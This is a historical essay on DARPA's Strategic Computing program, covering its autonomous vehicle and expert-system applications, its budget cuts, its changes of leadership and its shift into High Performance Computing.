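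On 6 November 1987, the day after the ALV's best demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to Denver to review the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the program "too much demo-driven." He said Martin spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration, when it should have been combining the new ones SC was paying for. Kanade had a stake in the matter, since his own university was developing Navlab, but an observer from BDM, a firm that helped DARPA manage SC, had also worried that the demonstrations were pushing Martin to cut corners.

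DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the ALV as a test bed, but few researchers used it, and those who came mostly wanted images to take back to their laboratories. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. Running the test bed would cost another $3–4 million a year, and related research about $2 million more. The Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled the ALV in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

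### Pull with and without a customer

Roland and Shiman conclude that "instead of pulling technology, the original ALV stifled it." The vehicle and the research started at the same time, so Martin had to begin with existing parts. Its engineers then avoided newer, riskier parts because they feared failing in public. The ALV also used money that DARPA might have spent on the research.

This describes 1985 and early 1986 well but the later period less well, because research began to reach the vehicle shortly before DARPA gave up on it. From the summer of 1986, Carnegie Mellon supplied Martin with software for planning paths, detecting obstacles and processing images. In 1987 Martin installed Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had developed under SC, and reorganized the software so that engineers could swap parts of it more easily.

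The Good Science Project suggests that the ALV may have done more to shape the technology base than the other two applications combined. Testing on real roads exposed weaknesses that had not shown up in the laboratory, and DARPA shifted its support to Carnegie Mellon once Martin proved poor at using new research. This account gives the ALV a good deal of credit for Navlab, which Kelly had at first resisted. Navlab also weakens the case against applications in general. It too had to drive outdoors, but it had no yearly public test to pass, so its builders could run it at ten centimeters a second while they tried something new. In 1995 a later Navlab steered itself for 98 percent of a drive from Washington to San Diego. Its software drew partly on neural networks, which learn from examples and which SC had largely passed over. The comparison suggests that the scheduled public demonstrations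 did more harm than the decision to build a vehicle.

The Navy's fleet battle-management program also had a customer, which the ALV lacked. It was meant to give the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor five expert systems for jobs such as tracking the readiness of ships and comparing American forces with hostile ones. The Navy set the requirements. The developers worked in a room near the operations center and fed their prototypes the same data the headquarters was receiving, but kept the prototypes isolated so that a mistake could do no damage. Naval officers tried each version and told the programmers what to change.

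The first of these systems entered testing in June 1986. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, the program could cut work that used to take fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes. It also used SC's research on language. A BBN program called IRUS let officers question the computer in ordinary English, with a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words that included Navy terms. Roland and Shiman call the fleet program the most successful of the original applications and a model for handing technology to the armed services.

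They draw the lesson that a service has to support an application made for it, and DARPA did run its next program for unmanned ground vehicles jointly with the Army. But the Navy's developers also had an easier technical problem, because their data was already in a form computers could use and they needed no vision system. An unfinished planning program can also still be useful, since an officer can ignore a bad suggestion, while a vehicle that misreads the road drives off it. So we can't tell from the Navy's success alone how much the service's support mattered.

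The Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating expert systems meant to advise a combat pilot, is a useful check because it had an engaged customer and a harder problem. The Air Force's own laboratory did most of the planning, and the contractors, Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, agreed to pay half the development costs. In March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action in a simulated flight. The computing for 30 minutes of flying took 180 minutes. The developers expected faster computers to close that gap, and the Good Science Project reports that computers improved about as quickly as the developers had assumed.

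The software was the bigger problem because it could not recognize certain maneuvers or accurately predict where the aircraft would end up after them. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach the cockpit, although later projects used some of its parts. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, two of the Air Force officers who ran the program, wrote that it "often needed nonexistent technology." They considered this partly a success because the program was meant to show researchers what technology was missing.

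The ALV is therefore weak evidence against demand pull as Cooper first described it, because no one in the Army was demanding the vehicle. The Pilot's Associate is stronger evidence of the limits of demand pull. The Air Force told developers which faults mattered most and helped pay to fix them, but still could not get software that nobody knew how to write. Demand pull worked best at Pearl Harbor, where much of the necessary technology was already within reach.

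### Eight schemes

Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on SC. The first was DARPA's tradition of backing risky research, followed by Kahn's personal direction, Cooper's applications, Conway's attention to process and Ohlander's plan for integration. The last three came from Amarel, Jack Schwartz and Squires, who ran DARPA's computing offices after Kahn. Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA managed SC "erratically" and that its parts connected "haphazardly and incompletely."

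The evidence supports that conclusion, but referring to eight methods makes it sound as if DARPA tried them all. The authors describe the agency's tradition as more a philosophy than a technique. Conway never had the authority to implement her ideas, and Ohlander's plan remained a draft. SC's early years therefore show what happened when nobody coordinated the work, but provide much less evidence about whether good coordination would have succeeded.

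Alic finds the authors' picture of DARPA's management "unsettling" and complains that they give no plain verdict on the program as a whole. But he thinks it would be misleading to call SC a failure, because it mixed research with development and there are few ways to measure such a program. Its technical goals depended on one another and had to shift as researchers settled uncertainties and ran into new problems. DARPA also had to satisfy armed services that had little patience for research without a foreseeable use in a major weapon.

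On this view, some changes of direction were a reasonable response to what people were learning. The Navy's developers succeeded in large part because they changed their programs whenever officers found faults in them. DARPA changed direction too little on the ALV. It kept adding demonstrations while the vision software fell behind, and dropped the milestones only five months before it canceled the vehicle.

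## Changes of leadership and the move to High Performance Computing

By February 1985, SC had disappeared from DARPA's organization chart as a separate program in the director's office, and it did not reappear until June 1986. Its founders soon left too, Conway in March 1985, Cooper in July and Kahn in September. The work went on because most of the research was already under way and the program managers knew what they wanted to buy. At the end of 1985, SC was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions. But five DARPA offices had parts of the program, and it was unclear who could approve its spending.

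### Amarel's office and its budget

Saul Amarel, who took over IPTO that September, had founded the computer science department at Rutgers University and had long worked on artificial intelligence. Earlier heads of IPTO had come up through the office, but Amarel spent only two months there with Kahn before taking charge. Several other candidates had turned the job down. Amarel accepted it after Buffalano, Cooper's deputy, promised him $192 million for the office.

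Amarel agreed with Cooper that an application could give scattered research projects a common purpose, but he doubted the plan's call for generic artificial intelligence systems. He thought the right reasoning method for a program depended on its knowledge of the problem, so a vision system built to steer a vehicle would probably do badly on an assembly line. He also disliked having eleven vision contractors build separate pieces for Carnegie Mellon to fit together later, and wanted them to work directly on one system. In practice he encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on Navlab, which did little for the ALV.

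His doubts about generic systems proved sound for expert systems. SC was paying two California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop "shells," which supply the reasoning machinery and leave the user to add the rules. Teknowledge had no product on the market when DARPA chose it. Its shell came in late, lacked much of what the company had promised, and did not sell. IntelliCorp improved a product it already had, but its researchers each worked on their own part and nobody made the parts work together. Both companies went back to writing custom software.

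Amarel's main achievement was reuniting the two offices that Cooper had separated in 1984. They had begun to duplicate each other's work, with EAO funding its own vision research and IPTO its own vehicle. In March 1986 Amarel persuaded Robert Duncan, the new director of DARPA, to merge them into the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO). Kelly became special assistant for SC, and no office could spend SC money without his signature. This gave the program one official who could see all its spending, though Amarel still oversaw the research and Kelly the applications.

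Money ran short just as the new office opened. James Tegnalia, DARPA's acting director after Cooper, preferred weapons to computers and held back some of the money Buffalano had promised. Congress then cut defense research, and in December 1985 the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act imposed automatic cuts on the federal budget. Reagan exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the rest of the Defense Department had to absorb their share. The computing offices took 62 percent of the cuts to DARPA's technical offices.

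| Budget for fiscal 1986 | January 1986 | Summer 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| ISTO (IPTO and EAO before the merger) | $244.5 million | $169.4 million |
| SC money within that budget | $123.5 million | $83.4 million |
| SC computer architecture | $40.2 million | $24.9 million |
| SC artificial intelligence | $21.5 million | $19.8 million |

The managers of artificial intelligence spread their cuts evenly, but Stephen Squires, who ran the architecture program, protected his prototype computers. Their budget fell only from $19.5 million to $18.7 million, while he cut everything else, mainly software tools and performance measurement, from $20.8 million to $6.2 million. (Roland and Shiman call this a cut of 86 percent in their text, but the figures in their notes work out to 70 percent.) Squires also got $15.2 million for fiscal 1987 from the Strategic Defense Initiative in return for help with its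 computers. Critics had earlier suspected SC of being a front for missile defense.

Some insiders blame the cuts for SC's failure to achieve more. The cuts explain why some applications never got the expected parallel computers and why researchers had few machines for developing software. They explain much less about artificial intelligence, which lost only about 8 percent of its SC money that year. Both expert-system shells failed even though DARPA renewed their contracts during the cuts.

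### Schwartz and the wave

Amarel went back to Rutgers in the fall of 1987, after spending much of his two years defending his budget. His successor, Jack Schwartz, was a mathematician at New York University who had helped design a parallel computer. Schwartz took the job as a favor to Craig Fields, who was then effectively running DARPA.

Schwartz thought DARPA was too small to decide where computing would go. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers. Schwartz compared SC to a swimmer struggling against the current toward a chosen destination, and he wanted DARPA to act more like a surfer, who waits for a wave and rides it. Managers would look for fields that were already advancing and invest where a modest sum would carry them much further.

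He did not think artificial intelligence was such a field. He accepted that intelligent machines were possible, but he thought computers were still too slow, programs that handled small problems broke down on large ones, and more funding would not supply the missing ideas. He compared the effort to trying to row to the moon, which would fail however many people rowed. In a 1987 encyclopedia article he had argued that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for narrow tasks. Amarel had seen much the same weakness and asked for more specialized systems, but Schwartz moved money away from artificial intelligence.

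ISTO's budget for artificial intelligence and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in Schwartz's budget for 1989. He told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no funding after fiscal 1990, and he ended the ALV. But he gave more to Navlab and to speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests of progress. He also started programs in neural networks and machine learning. He spared an Army planning system, AirLand Battle Management, partly because the Army liked it and was about to take it over.

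Many researchers thought Schwartz had made up his mind in advance. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy led a presentation of measured progress over three years in speech, language and autonomous driving. Schwartz told them that he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas." Richard Fikes, who had led the work at IntelliCorp, called his review "Kafkaesque" because each contractor stood alone at the far end of a hotel dining hall and had fifteen minutes to justify his funding. Edward Feigenbaum, however, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly. Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's managers for artificial intelligence, compiled a list of more than eighty systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage. He argued that the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of research. His case helped persuade Fields to restore much of the basic research money for 1991.

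The Carnegie Mellon researchers had a point, because speech recognition was improving through steady work on existing methods, and a manager who looks only for new ideas may miss that kind of progress. Schwartz seems to have recognized this progress in his budget, if not in the meeting. Events outside DARPA supported him on expert systems. Companies selling them were delivering products more slowly than their investors expected, and the market for the specialized computers that ran them was collapsing.

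Schwartz was closer to technology push than to demand pull, since he based DARPA's funding on the state of the research and gave little weight to Cooper's applications. But Kahn believed that DARPA could push a field forward, while Schwartz thought it could do little more than speed up a field that was already moving. Branwen's *ARPA and SCI*, subtitled "Surfing AI," favors Schwartz's approach. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to get a field moving first. No military service had asked for the ARPANET, and a manager who waited for clear signs that the field was moving might never have built it.

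### How Squires managed parallel computing

Schwartz saw parallel computing as the wave of the late 1980s, and Squires had been managing it since SC began. Squires came to DARPA from the National Security Agency in August 1983 and stayed for ten years. That gave him time to start a project, learn from it and start its successor, a chance few others in SC had.

Squires drew his first lesson from ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer that DARPA began funding at the University of Illinois in the 1960s. Its designers used new processors, memory, storage and circuit boards all at once. When the chip supplier fell a year behind, they had to use smaller chips, which disrupted the whole design. Construction costs rose from $8 million to $31 million, and software doubled the total. The builders completed only one of the four planned sections, and it ran at about a twentieth of the speed intended for the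 full machine. Kahn still thought the project worthwhile because it proved the concept, produced useful components and was for a time the world's fastest computer on some problems. Squires called the project "pure frontal assault." Gilliam, writing for the Good Science Project, finds that the project's overruns and delays strongly shaped how Squires later managed his own contractors.

Squires called his remedy "gray coding," after a way of counting in binary in which only one digit changes at each step. A contractor would put one new technology into a machine, test it, keep it if it worked, and only then try the next. If the machine failed, the engineers would know where to look. Intel built its Touchstone computers this way. The first added better input and output to an existing Intel design, the second brought in a new processor, and the third used a faster network to connect more processors.

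Gray coding limited the risk within one machine. To decide which machines deserved more money, Squires used a "maturity model" with four stages:

1. Researchers work out a new design in theory.
2. They simulate it or build a small prototype.
3. They build a full working prototype, to show that the design is useful and that a company could manufacture it.
4. A company produces the machine for sale.

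A project that made good progress could move up a stage and receive more money. If it made little progress in about two years, DARPA would end it. At the third stage, Squires usually required a university to work with a manufacturer, and he required software along with the hardware. He supported several competing designs at once. Contractors had to let others use what they developed with SC money. When he canceled Columbia University's Non-Von computer, for example, another contractor took over its method of reading many disks at once.

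This gave technology push a regular way to recognize a bad project and stop paying for it, which Kahn's version had lacked. It worked best with the Connection Machine, designed by Danny Hillis of MIT and built by his company, Thinking Machines. The full machine had about 65,000 very simple processors, all carrying out the same instruction on different data. DARPA first paid $3 million for a quarter-size version, which the company finished in May 1985, six weeks early. The full version was running by the end of that year and on sale the following spring.

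Squires did not always follow his own rules. He funded BBN's Monarch, which needed new processors, switches, memory controllers and circuit boards all at once, much as ILLIAC IV had. BBN enlarged the design, apparently without permission, and quietly dropped the project in 1989 as costs rose. Roland and Shiman suspect that Squires worked out his method gradually and later remembered it as his plan from the start.

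The Connection Machine also shows why parallel computing gained while artificial intelligence lost. Hillis designed it for artificial intelligence, and the first model had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which scientists use for very large and very small numbers. The second model, introduced in April 1987, added this hardware. Scientists already had problems they could divide among thousands of processors, such as simulating fluid flow. Programs for reasoning were much harder to divide, as Kahn had warned in 1983.

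Soon after Schwartz arrived, Squires proposed a five-year program to build computers capable of a trillion operations a second. Schwartz supported it and moved what money he could from artificial intelligence and applications into parallel computing. Anyone could check whether a computer had reached that speed, but nobody had a comparable test for machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman argue that speed eventually became an end in itself for Squires. The maturity model did little to prevent this, because it tracked whether a machine worked and could be manufactured, not whether it advanced artificial intelligence.

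### From SC to High Performance Computing

Other federal agencies also wanted faster computers, chiefly for scientific calculation. In 1983 the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering, and Technology (FCCSET), which coordinated research across the government, set up panels on supercomputing. Kahn chaired one, whose 1985 report included a pyramid almost identical to SC's, but with scientific computing alongside artificial intelligence. In 1987 the White House science office used the council's work to propose a national strategy for High Performance Computing (HPC), with $1.74 billion of new money over five years. The strategy kept SC's approach to parallel computers, gave networks a large role and left out artificial intelligence.

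A second White House plan, in September 1989, listed "grand challenges" for the computers, such as predicting the climate, designing drugs and understanding nuclear fusion. These challenges were supposed to pull the technology forward, as Cooper's applications had been in SC. But Roland and Shiman say that the planners collected problems to suit machines Squires was already developing. If so, the plan was closer to technology push, with the applications added afterward.

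Fields worried that Congress would soon ask what SC had achieved. In 1989, shortly before he became director of DARPA, he made Schwartz put Squires in charge of SC. Squires set out to write the annual report but instead produced a plan for 1990–95, known as "Strategic Computing 2." It required every project to make something that another project or an outside customer could use, and to plan how to hand it over. The 1983 plan had badly needed such a rule. The new plan also added networking and moved machine intelligence from the top of the pyramid into the general category of software.

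DARPA never released it. The agency published no annual report on SC after 1988, and Fields did not mention the program by name at the budget hearings of March 1990. The next month the Bush administration removed him as director, after he had used DARPA money to support an American company that was talking to Japanese investors. The White House saw that support as the government picking winners in a commercial market.

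Barry Boehm, a software specialist from the aerospace company TRW, had become head of ISTO in November 1989. He restored the artificial intelligence funding that Schwartz had cut and chose smaller, more practical applications. One of these, the Dynamic Analysis and Reprogramming Tool (DART), used expert systems to plan military transport. In 1990 American forces used it to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. In June 1991 DARPA split ISTO into an office for software and intelligent systems under Boehm and one for computers under Squires.

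Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act, sponsored by Senator Al Gore, in December 1991. The administration had requested $638 million for HPC across all agencies for fiscal 1992, compared with the $132 million SC received in its best year. In May 1993 Congress's auditors criticized DARPA for putting too much into hardware while the software was "too primitive" to make parallel computers useful. They also confirmed that DARPA had made no major purchases from rivals of Intel and Thinking Machines. SC formally ended on 30 June, and Squires lost his post soon afterward. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.

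### Rescue, retreat or a new name

HPC used methods similar to SC's, but its purpose was different. Roland and Shiman describe HPC as SC extended to the whole government, without Cooper's influence. Under the 1983 plan for SC, DARPA wanted fast computers as a means to intelligent ones. In August 1983 Cooper told a conference on supercomputers that SC would concentrate on artificial intelligence, and that conventional supercomputers had little use outside the national laboratories. War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign policy, instead traces SC to DARPA's recognition in the early 1980s that the armed forces urgently needed high-performance computing, which would make HPC the same strategy with a new name.

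HPC in effect rescued the parallel computers, because Squires's budget for developing them had stalled at around $20 million a year and the new program offered money that SC could not. A research agency also ought to move funds from a stalled field to a promising one. Still, the machines were hard to program, and many Connection Machines seem to have sat idle in laboratories. The cuts of 1986 had fallen hardest on the tools that might have made programming them easier.

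DARPA also abandoned SC's goal of combining chips, computers and software in one intelligent machine, though it continued to fund artificial intelligence. It never explained this change to Congress, and the new name made it easier not to. An open review could have examined whether the vision and expert-system projects had failed through bad management or because nobody knew how to do the work.

The change had causes beyond Schwartz's skepticism and Squires's ambition. Different managers would still have faced the budget cuts, the collapse of the expert-system market and other agencies' demand for supercomputers. They might have kept more money in artificial intelligence, as Boehm did, but they probably could not have produced the machine promised in 1983.

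### What the program produced

In their 2002 assessment, Roland and Shiman consider SC's support for research facilities one of its clearest successes, particularly MOSIS, which manufactured chips from researchers' own designs. They call parallel computing the most visible achievement but stress that few problems suited the machines. Expert systems and vision were the great disappointments, although planning systems such as DART and the Navy's proved useful.

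They also say that speech and language research met or exceeded the goals of 1983, which seems generous for speech. By late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy. But the May 1983 draft had set a goal of ten thousand words for office use, and in 1990 the speech program still could not cope with noise and stress.

Overall, they judge that SC failed to connect its parts into a system but "probably spent its funding as effectively as any government research program." They admit that their history can't provide the full technical review that a billion-dollar program deserves, so their verdict rests more on impression than on measurement.

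Later progress makes SC's bet on parallel computing look better. The leading AI systems of 2026 use neural networks that run on massively parallel chips, and they handle speech and images far better than SC's systems did. SC was right that AI would need such hardware, but most AI software of SC's time could not take advantage of it.
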